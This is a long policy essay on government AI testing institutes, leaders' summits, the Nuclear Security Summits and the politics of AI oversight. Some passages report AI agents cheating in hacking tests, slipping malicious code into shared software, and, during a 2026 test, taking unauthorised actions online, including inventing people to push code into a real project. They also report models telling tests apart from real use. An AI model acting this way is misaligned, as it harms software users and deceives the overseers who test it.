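Much of the document is about avoiding misleading scores. Testers who keep improving their instructions on the same questions they use for the final result will overstate how good the model is. The guidance therefore suggests dividing the questions into three groups: a handful for trying things out, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the end. It also suggests that testers compare an AI marker's scores with human judgements, keep full records, and read transcripts to see whether the model cheated or showed signs of knowing it was in a test.

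Evaluators should also report how uncertain a score is. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion piece from the Canadian institute (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. That model might score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions, so a rival that scores 87% may be no better.

The guidance covers only tests scored by software, and mostly tests of what a model can do. It leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model makes a person more capable of causing harm, and tests of how a model tends to behave when left to itself. These tests matter most for the dangers governments worry about. The guidance also leaves out how to interpret results, although the Network's founding statement named shared approaches to interpreting tests as part of the Network's work.

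Some of this is a matter of time, and the members say in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that they will work on agents next. Interpreting results is harder, because the institutes could agree that a certain result means a model can carry out a certain attack, but only their governments can decide whether that risk is acceptable.

### Testing a model before its release

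National institutes do most of the work on the newest models by themselves or in pairs. The British institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, and it published about forty reports and announcements in the first ten months of 2026.

Companies voluntarily give testers access to their models. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic said in 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with versions closed to the public and internal security information. The testers measure what a model can do, often with some of its safeguards switched off, because a thief or a hostile government might get hold of the model in that state. They also attack the safeguards to see whether an ordinary user could get past them. The company then hears the findings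 and decides whether to make changes and when to release the model.

The British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026 and found it to be the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from beginning to end. Scores on such tests need checking because models sometimes try to cheat. In hacking tests where a model has to find a hidden piece of text while following set rules, GPT-5.5 tried to cheat in 11.4% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rates for the other four models in that study ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%.

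The safeguards were the weaker part of the process. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with them, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious attack method they had verified. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the British institute could not run the tests it needed to confirm this, so the public had to take the company's word for the final version. Testing had probably made the model safer, since Anthropic has also changed its defences in response to the institute's findings, but it had not established that the model was safe to release.

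Independent tests can still show things that a company's own tests miss. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors had flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. On 28 September the British institute published a different simulation, in which Astra tried more often than earlier OpenAI models to slip malicious code into software that other people rely on. Both results may be correct, since the tasks were different. But a reader who had seen only the company's figures would have had a more favourable view of Astra, which had been on sale for more than three weeks when the institute published its results.

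The institute also caused an incident during a hacking test in the summer of 2026, when it gave agents access to the open internet and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. Its researchers later counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The code was rejected, and investigators found no harm. OpenAI noted that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were allowed to do online, and the institute listed this as a possible cause.

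The institute published a report on the incident, tightened its security and explained in October why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests. The institute was more open about its mistake than governments or companies usually are, but the episode also gave companies a defensible reason to be careful about whom they let test their models.

### Losing and regaining access

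In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without first giving it to the British institute. Two weeks later Politico reported that the White House, through the office of the president's cyber director, had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had checked them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

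The Trump administration dropped the request within weeks, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change and gave some of the credit to King Charles's meeting in Scotland. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

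The British testers lost access because of a request from another country's government, although their skill was never in question and they had years of experience, good relations with both companies and more money than any comparable body. Their minister regained access through politics. This fits the pattern Hoffmann described, because the trouble began when the newest models became useful for attacking computer systems.

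Better technical work can make companies more willing to give access to their models. A secure test laboratory reassures a company that its model will not leak, and useful findings give it a reason to return. Only a law can make access compulsory, however. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but that power covers only models on the European market. A company can keep its most capable model for its own use or for customers elsewhere.

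### The International AI Safety Report

The institutes test particular models. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, more broadly summarises what scientists know about the capabilities of general-purpose AI, its risks and the ways of managing them. Independent researchers led by Yoshua Bengio write the text, and a panel nominated by governments and international organisations comments on drafts. For the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the panel had representatives from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, and gave only technical feedback. Neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy, and governments do not approve the text line by line.

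More than a hundred experts contributed to the second and latest edition, published in February 2026. They found that AI models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. They also described an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may choose a measure that proves useless, while one that waits for proof may act too late. In October 2025, Bengio's team had started publishing shorter updates between editions because the field was moving too fast for an annual report.

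It is hard to trace any government or company decision clearly to the report. The New Delhi Declaration, issued within weeks of the second edition, commits nobody to act on the risks the report describes. The best argument for the report's influence is that people who worked on it also helped shape policy, as Haas would have predicted. Bengio and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the January 2025 edition, helped lead the group that drafted the section on reducing severe risks in the EU's code of practice. But the European Commission chose the two men for their expertise, and might have received much the same code from them without the report.

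The report may also be useful to ministers in countries without an AI institute, who can read a single summary by researchers from many countries instead of relying on what companies say. Nobody has measured how many ministers read it.

### What more technical work could fix

No company has to obey an institute's findings. More research could make those findings harder to ignore, for example by showing that models above a certain score can carry out a particular attack on a real network. Someone with authority would then have to impose a consequence for exceeding that score. A legislature could forbid the release of a model until independent testers had checked the final version of its safeguards, which would have closed the gap in the GPT-5.5 case. The American government has begun to impose duties on developers. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October 2026 that they must report security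 incidents involving their models.

Technical work can partly make up for China's absence from the Network. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so foreign institutes can test them without asking permission. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. The British institute also found that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

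Tests of published models do not reveal what Chinese companies keep private or what accidents happen in their laboratories. To learn about these, the institutes would need Chinese counterparts who were free to talk. Expert contact is possible, since a Chinese scientist sat on the advisory panel for the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report. But NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the American institute's aims in taking part in the Network. An institute director cannot invite China into a body that the American government uses partly for that purpose.

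Technical work can help most with the differences in capacity between members. In the third joint exercise only three members ran the hacking tests, but the Canadian, Kenyan and South Korean institutes helped to analyse the transcripts. The Kenyan institute also wrote ten fraud tasks and reviewed answers in Kiswahili, which few of the larger institutes could have done well. The British and Singaporean institutes give away their testing software, so a new institute does not have to build its own. The French institute has published advice that testers with little money should start with quick tests and go further only if the results give them a reason to. None of this gives a small institute the computing power or the security clearances to examine an unreleased frontier model, and it can get those only if ministers decide to pay for them.

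## How long leaders' attention lasts

Ministers decide how much to spend on the institutes, and they find the money more easily when their president or prime minister cares about AI safety. Sceptics of leaders' summits say this interest rises with alarming news and soon fades, and the record since 2023 largely supports them. But even brief interest can do lasting good if leaders use it to set up something that outlasts it. The Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 show what tends to survive.

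### The issue-attention cycle

The classic account of short attention comes from the economist Anthony Downs. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he argued that American public interest in a domestic problem usually passes through five stages:

1. The problem exists, and is often at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that someone can solve the problem quickly.
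3. People gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices, partly because many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines as some people become discouraged, some feel threatened and some get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its second stage.
5. The problem receives little attention, apart from occasional revivals. But the organisations that governments created while interest was high "almost always persist", and often have some effect.

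The Bletchley summit, held a year after ChatGPT's release, fits the second stage fairly well. By the Paris summit, leaders were talking more about what safety rules might cost their economies, as in the third stage. But such stages are easy to fit to events afterwards, and Downs was describing voters, while a president can stay interested in a subject that the public has forgotten.

Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through the issue-attention cycle if it hurt only a minority, if a majority or a powerful minority benefited from its causes, and if it was no longer exciting. AI risk arguably met all three conditions in 2025. It became exciting again in 2026, when AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers.

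For supporters of technical bodies, the theory's important claim is that organisations persist. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which President Lyndon Johnson's administration had set up to fight poverty and which still existed in 1972. President Nixon began dismantling it the next year, and a successor agency closed in 1981, but other departments had taken over some of the office's programmes, including Head Start for preschool children.

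Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the pattern across the whole American federal government. They recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which it created, replaced or abolished an organisation. This activity had a clear peak decade in almost every policy area. In the five areas they could compare, such as defence and education, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it. This is an odd measure of persistence, since it counts closing an office as activity. But the government also tended to create more new organisations after the peak than before it.

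After the first burst of interest, the most common event was for one organisation to replace another with a similar job. The British AI institute, for example, began as a taskforce, then became a safety institute and then a security institute within two years.

### Windows of opportunity

The political scientist John Kingdon was more hopeful about short bursts of attention. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) summarises the theory he published in 1984 after studying how the American federal government chose its priorities. Kingdon described three separate "streams". In the first, attention jumps to a problem, often after an accident. In the second, specialists slowly develop solutions and adjust them until they seem workable, affordable and acceptable. In the third, political conditions change, for example when a new party takes power. Major policy change becomes possible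 only when the three streams come together, in a brief "window of opportunity".

Leaders' attention shifts much faster than specialists can develop a good policy, and most opportunities to act pass before anyone uses them. Specialists therefore have to prepare their proposals in advance and wait for a problem to which they apply. Nuclear experts, for example, had reporting guidelines ready before the Chernobyl accident.

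If Kingdon is right, leaders' short attention is a weaker objection to summits than it appears, provided that technical bodies keep working between windows. But the theory is hard to test, because a researcher can describe almost any successful reform afterwards as a meeting of three streams. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves discuss how to turn a flexible metaphor into something researchers can measure.

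### Leaders who have left office

A leader's attention can also end because the leader loses power. Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* lists eight national leaders who took part in the Seoul leaders' session, held by video on 21 May 2024: Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea, Rishi Sunak of Britain, Justin Trudeau of Canada, Olaf Scholz of Germany, Fumio Kishida of Japan, Lawrence Wong of Singapore, Giorgia Meloni of Italy and Emmanuel Macron of France. Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States. *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (Jie, 2024) includes Australia among the participants, but neither article names its representative.

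Five of the eight leaders have since left office. Sunak lost an election six weeks after the session, and Kishida stepped down that October. In 2025 Trudeau resigned, Scholz lost an election, and South Korea's constitutional court removed Yoon, who had declared martial law. Only Macron, Wong and Meloni could still be in office in December 2026.

At that rate, a group of leaders loses about a third of its members each year. The worked example of a leader's promise assumed a 30% chance that a successor would have to decide whether to keep it, which is about right for a single year. Over the two and a half years since Seoul, the figure was 62%. With the other numbers unchanged, the chance that the government keeps the promise falls from 65% to about half:

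(0.38 × 80%) + (0.62 × 30%) = 49%

Eight leaders are a small sample, and a country can stay interested after its leader leaves office. Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan all changed leaders, and each signed either the Call for Control in September 2026 or the Paris Call in November. The list published by the President of the Republic of Finland includes Mark Carney and Friedrich Merz, who succeeded Trudeau and Scholz. Of the ten countries that backed the Seoul Declaration, only the United States, Italy and South Korea are on neither list of signatories.

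The summits' agenda has changed more than their participants. A new host gains little credit for repeating the last host's agenda, and Yoon's office presented Seoul's wider agenda as an achievement, according to Asia Business Daily. In July 2026 Velasco and colleagues still listed host-driven agendas among the limits on the summits' long-term effect. Even the G7 has this problem, despite its fixed membership and fifty years of practice. Japan used its 2023 presidency to start the Hiroshima process, which includes a code of conduct for AI developers. G7 officials updated the code's reporting system in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention the process in their texts a month later, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

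### What the Nuclear Security Summits achieved

In a speech in Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama called on the world to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Terrorists could probably build a crude bomb if they had enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium, but they could not make either material themselves. Governments could therefore prevent an attack by guarding the material better or getting rid of it.

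Obama hosted the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in 2010. Of the 47 countries there, 38 sent a head of state or government, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. Leaders met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

The organisers of the Nuclear Security Summits expected each leader to bring a "house gift", a specific step their own government would take. Groups of governments could also bring a "gift basket", a joint promise that went further than the communiqué every participant had to accept. Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, counted more than 935 commitments over the four summits, an average of 18 per country. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) counted only 260 national commitments at the first three, and reported that governments had carried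 out more than three quarters of them.

Many of the results were physical. By the White House's count, governments removed or diluted enough material for over 150 nuclear weapons, from more than 50 facilities in 30 countries. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium, enough for four bombs, and finished in 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea. Fifteen countries improved physical security at their sites or acquired security or detection equipment, according to Kutchesfahani and colleagues, and more than thirty updated their laws, regulations or official structures for nuclear security.

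The summits also revived a stalled treaty amendment. In 2005 governments had agreed to amend the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which had mainly covered material in transit between countries. The amendment extended it to material in storage and use, and to nuclear facilities. Few governments ratified it at first, but the number rose fivefold between 2009 and 2016 and reached the required 101 just before the last summit.

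Some of this would have happened anyway. The United States had been paying to remove dangerous material since the 1990s and expanded that work after the September 2001 attacks. The number of countries with weapons-usable material has fallen from more than 50 to 22, but the higher figure dates from well before the first summit. Neakrase (2026), in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, credits the summit period with a smaller change, in which fifteen countries gave up their civilian stocks. The White House, judging its own project, argued that the summits had a "forcing effect" on governments, and the late rush of ratifications supports that.

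### After the leaders stopped meeting

By 2016 leaders were tired of the summits and agreed to end them. They divided the work among five existing organisations and partnerships, including the UN, the IAEA and the police organisation Interpol, and endorsed an action plan for each. They also created the Nuclear Security Contact Group, in which the sherpas and other senior officials would track the promises. Twenty-nine countries agreed it would meet at least once a year, according to the European Leadership Network's *After NSS glamour, sustainability questions linger*. The article also warned that without high-level leadership, nuclear security could go from being a matter of high politics to a technical concern.

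Progress on nuclear security slowed sharply after the summits ended in 2016. Neakrase reports that only two countries have eliminated their weapons-usable nuclear material since then, compared with fifteen during the six years of summits. The Nuclear Security Contact Group struggled to keep senior officials involved and became dormant during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2024, governments at the IAEA's ministerial conference on nuclear security failed for the first time to agree on a declaration.

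The technical organisations did not make up for the leaders' absence. Roth and Bunn found in *Assessing Progress on Nuclear Security Action Plans* that the five plans mostly endorsed work already under way, and that none of the organisations had taken over a substantial part of the summits' role. Spending by the IAEA's nuclear security division fell 37% in two years, from €38 million in 2016–17 to €28 million the next year and €24 million the year after. Laura Holgate, who had prepared the summits for Obama, wrote less than two years after the last one that working-level officials "often seem to have forgotten about the pledges their leaders made".

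The decline had other causes besides the end of the summits. Countries that found it easy to give up their material had probably done so by 2016, and those that still had material included states with nuclear weapons. Some IAEA members resented plans that came from meetings they hadn't been invited to. Holgate also blamed Russian efforts to undermine anything that looked like a legacy of the summits. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine then took up much of the remaining attention.

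Some of the work continued without any summits. Twenty more countries joined the amended convention within about four years of its entry into force. Its members held the required review conference in 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and agreed on a substantive text by consensus. A few of the gift baskets also survived, each led by one or two governments. Belgium and the United States still lead one on threats from people who work at nuclear sites, and its 2024 symposium attracted participants from more than 50 countries.

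So officials did better with a legal deadline or a narrow job than with the Contact Group's task of keeping every government interested. AI safety has no treaty of this kind yet, and fewer of its achievements last. A country that has removed its last highly enriched uranium no longer has any to guard, but AI testers have to start again with each new model.

### The institutes' money and staff

The AI institutes have held up better than the Contact Group, and their own budgets and permanent staff are part of the reason.

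In Britain, Sunak's interest led to the AI safety institute's first funding, and the funding continued after he left office. His government provided the initial £100 million in 2023, and the institute had about thirty technical staff by May 2024. Labour won the July election and cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects that Sunak's government had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, but kept the institute. By 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than a hundred technical staff. It has also outlasted the premiership of Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer.

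The American institute never had comparable funds, even under a president who supported it. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. President Biden asked for about five times as much for 2025, but Congress never passed a full budget for that year and kept most spending near its existing level. Reliable figures for the size of the institute's staff are hard to find.

The institute survived the change of president under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. But continuing to test models did not give it a larger part in decisions. Tanner and colleagues point out that the president's executive order of June 2026 on early access to frontier models gave the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies. The institute's parent agency, the National Institute of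 Standards and Technology, received only a consultative role.

Canada is the clearest case of funding outlasting a leader. In April 2024 Trudeau announced C$50 million over five years for a safety institute, which opened that November. He left office four months later. The institute continued under his successor, Carney, and helped to explain the Network's testing guidance in 2026. Multi-year funding protects an institute from a new leader's inattention because nobody has to renew it each year.

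Three years is a short test, however. The IAEA's nuclear security spending stayed level for a year after the last summit and then fell, so today's AI budgets may still reflect decisions that leaders made when they were more interested. AI has also become more important to national security since 2023, so a government might now pay for hacking tests to protect its own computer systems even if its leader stopped attending AI summits.

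### Why leaders came back in autumn 2026

As late as July 2026, governments had priorities other than AI safety. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance that month, its organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only type of participant to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. At their June summit in Évian, G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies, but their main AI commitments concerned protecting children. They also discussed supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

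Pressure was already building outside government. A new UN scientific panel on AI reported that the length of the software tasks AI agents could handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. In July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. All three supported independent testing and an American-led body to oversee it, but they disagreed about the US government's role (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*).

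The September Call gave two reasons for acting. AI systems had recently got around safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real computers, and leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace efforts to manage the risks. The incidents probably mattered more, because scientists had been issuing such warnings since before Bletchley and leaders had still lost interest. A break-in at a real company was new, and the kind of dramatic event that starts Downs's second stage.

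Leaders turned this concern into a joint text through personal contacts. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Carney about the plan. Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Macron on Saint Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland.

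American policy may also have brought these leaders together. They and their aides told the reporters they considered the United States reluctant to address the risks. Støre said he heard the American president saying that only beating China mattered. No institute director could have assembled such a coalition so quickly, although a leader gives up very little by signing a short appeal.

### Whether technical work shaped what they signed

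Several of the leaders' requests, such as testing before deployment, matched what the institutes had been doing since 2024. The Paris signatories promised a standard format for test results four months after the Network completed its guidance on running and reporting tests. Kingdon would expect this, because leaders in a hurry tend to adopt whatever specialists have ready.

But the resemblance doesn't prove that the institutes influenced the texts. Governments had backed safety testing at Bletchley before any institute had tested a model. The company heads had also asked for independent testing two months before the Call, and several were in regular contact with governments. The journalists' account of the Call's origins mentions leaders and their aides but no institute staff. The request that evaluators have "sufficient access" is the part most likely to reflect practical experience, since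 access had been the British testers' main difficulty.

Scientific reports may have had more influence on how leaders described the danger. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion of the summer's meetings. Its participants thought that views of AI risk were converging across international forums, and they gave part of the credit to the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel. In Kingdon's terms, the UN panel's leaders contributed to the first stream but deliberately stayed out of the second by making no policy recommendations, because they feared that doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

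Technical bodies were least prepared for the last question the Call's signatories raised, about an institution that would bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such an institution needs agreed thresholds, but governments had none, and the Network's guidance did not cover how to interpret a test result. When leaders were paying attention, nobody could give them a threshold and a tested procedure for acting on it. Leaders might have declined to use a threshold anyway, since a clear one would have obliged some of them to act against companies in their own countries.

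## Whether technical bodies escape partisan conflict

A government may want safety thresholds for AI and still prefer not to apply one to its country's leading company. Economists have studied a similar temptation in monetary policy, and many governments have dealt with it by leaving decisions to central bankers whom voters cannot remove. Supporters of technical bodies hope delegation can likewise protect AI safety from elections and party quarrels, but AI testing lacks most of the conditions that protect central banks. In 2026 the White House took much closer control of the American institute.

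### Why governments delegate decisions about inflation

In 1983 the economists Robert Barro and David Gordon explained how a government that dislikes inflation can still end up with too much of it. Unexpected inflation briefly lifts the economy, because workers have already agreed their wages and firms find it cheaper to hire. A government therefore has a reason to promise low inflation, wait until people have signed contracts that assume it, and then let prices rise faster. Workers and firms know this, so they don't believe the promise.

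In a simple version of their model, the government tries to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ½π² − β(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they signed their contracts, and β is the value the government puts on surprise inflation. The first term is the harm from inflation, and the second is the benefit of the brief lift.

Once people have signed, the government can no longer change πᵉ. A small rise in inflation then does harm in proportion to π and brings a benefit in proportion to β, so the government lets inflation rise until π equals β. If β is 4, inflation is 4%. But people can work this out and expect 4%, so nobody is surprised and the economy gets no boost. The loss is ½ × 4² = 8, whereas it would have been zero if everyone could rely on a promise of no inflation.

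Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 remedy was to appoint a central banker who cares more about inflation than the government does. A banker with a β of 1 chooses inflation of 1%, and people expect 1%. By the government's own formula, the loss falls to ½ × 1² = 0.5, so the government does better by handing the decision to someone who disagrees with it. Rogoff did not want the strictest banker possible, because such a person would do too little in a recession. This simple formula leaves recessions out.

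Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation only moves the problem. The government that wanted to break its promise now wants to overrule the banker. Suppose people have signed contracts expecting 1%, and the government steps in and sets inflation at 4%:

L = ½ × 4² − 4 × (4 − 1) = 8 − 12 = −4

Overruling the banker lowers the government's loss from 0.5 to −4, a gain of 4.5. Delegation therefore holds only if overruling also carries a penalty greater than 4.5. The government might have to get a law through parliament, pay more to borrow, or face a public that expects 4% inflation from then on.

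The gain from overruling equals half the square of the difference between the two values of β, so a stricter banker is more useful but also more tempting to overrule. If the penalty for overruling were only 2, the strictest banker the government would leave in charge would have a β of 2, and the loss would be 2 instead of 0.5. A government benefits from delegation roughly to the extent that it is willing to give up freedom.

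Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers showed in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation in the decades before Rogoff's idea became popular. The economist Adam Posen doubted that independence was the cause, arguing that countries with a strong financial industry opposed to inflation tended to have both low inflation and independent central banks. If he is right, legal independence lasts mainly where powerful people support it.

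### Where the comparison with AI testing fits and fails

Governments face a similar temptation in AI. Before a dangerous model exists, a government may want companies to believe that no model that fails a safety test will be released. But once its leading company has a finished model worth billions of dollars and a foreign competitor is close behind, the government has a strong reason to make an exception. Companies that expect an exception will spend less on safety. A tester who has a secure job and cares less than ministers do about the company's success could make the threat to block a release more believable.

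A central bank sets interest rates itself, while most AI institutes only give advice, which a government can ignore. It may even be able to do so privately. Inflation figures come out every month, but if a model fails a test and nobody publishes the result, voters and foreign governments won't know that ministers made an exception for it.

The law also protects central bankers better. Members of the US Federal Reserve's board serve terms of up to fourteen years, and a president can dismiss them only "for cause". When President Trump tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, in August 2025, she sued and stayed in her post while the courts considered the case. The director of the American AI institute has no such protection. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

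The model also assumes that the government shares the banker's aim and lacks only self-control. But a government that overrules its testers because it thinks safety rules hold back a valuable industry is carrying out its policy, as it may have promised voters it would, rather than giving in to temptation. Delegation is much harder to justify when it binds a new government to the promises of the one it defeated than when it helps a government keep its own.

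### Dropping the word "safety"

The Trump and Biden administrations differed on AI safety from the day Trump returned to office. On that day, 20 January 2025, he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in early February. On 11 February Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

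Three days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its staff would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child abuse. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. Britain and the United States had just refused to sign the Paris statement, so the timing makes it look as if Britain was trying to please Washington, though ministers had probably been preparing the change for longer than three days.

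On 3 June, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the American institute would become the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to CIO Dive, a trade publication, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators.

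The new mandate was narrower but still included testing. The centre stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and would be industry's main contact in the federal government for testing and joint research, according to NIST (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes its instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for harmful foreign influence through American adversaries' AI systems. The quoted examples do not include a model escaping human control, one of the dangers that had led governments to create the institutes.

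Observers immediately disagreed about what the change meant. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the institute's core mission would continue under a new name, and saw this as a sign of support from both parties. Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School thought the new name marked a change in priorities, away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competition with other countries (Carvao, 2025).

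The Network of institutes dropped "safety" from its name six months later, when its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and chose the present name, which refers to measurement instead. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) drew attention to the omission. The UK Government explained the change as a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the Network's purpose as building trust, which the government considered vital for people to adopt AI.

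By then neither the British nor the American member had "safety" in its name, so the old title no longer described them. American officials may also have found it easier to stay in a body devoted to measurement, though nobody has shown that they asked for the change. But Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea kept "safety" in the names of their institutes, and in November 2025 Australia announced that it would create an AI Safety Institute.

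### American opposition to global rules

The Trump administration has objected much more to international control of AI than to international measurement of it. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. A year later Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He said the United States would encourage AI rather than rein it in, but would watch it closely.

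Other speakers wanted more oversight. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent supervision. President Macron said countries had to be able to audit models themselves instead of depending on a few companies. The Brazilian president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said failing to regulate the large technology companies would be an unforgivable omission.

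The United States has nevertheless remained in the Network, whose guidance is not binding. American officials can agree with nine other members on how to score a test without accepting any limit on American companies. This is the best evidence that a technical label helps governments cooperate across a political divide. But the Network may be limited to such work, because if its members began to set thresholds above which no company should release a model, the White House might see little difference between the Network and the scheme Trump rejected.

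Trump sounded more cautious as the autumn went on. In early October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). He also asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and spoke of "minimum guardrails" after meeting Xi in Shenzhen. On 4 December he said of superintelligence, "We have to be a little bit careful with that," according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

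Trump's policy has changed less than his tone. When the White House presented its accord with AI companies on 29 September, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In November Trump was still telling foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation. Clayton's report, due around the start of February 2027, may show whether the president's caution will lead to any new duties for developers.

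### Who controls the American institute

In the spring of 2026 the American centre seemed to be gaining influence, and three more companies had agreed to let it test their models. Then on 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the most important decisions to other parts of the government (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

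A letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd (Senator Budd's office, 2026) describes the new arrangement. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, were to develop secret tests of how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks and decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would choose when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The American government thus decided to create a threshold, which the Network has not managed to do, but it gave the job to security and finance officials working in secret.

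About a week later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. They worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The centre would keep testing models, but for use inside the government.

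Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help a criminal do the same. But the British institute tested models from the same companies that summer and continued to publish results. The centre could probably have released scores and general findings without explaining the attacks.

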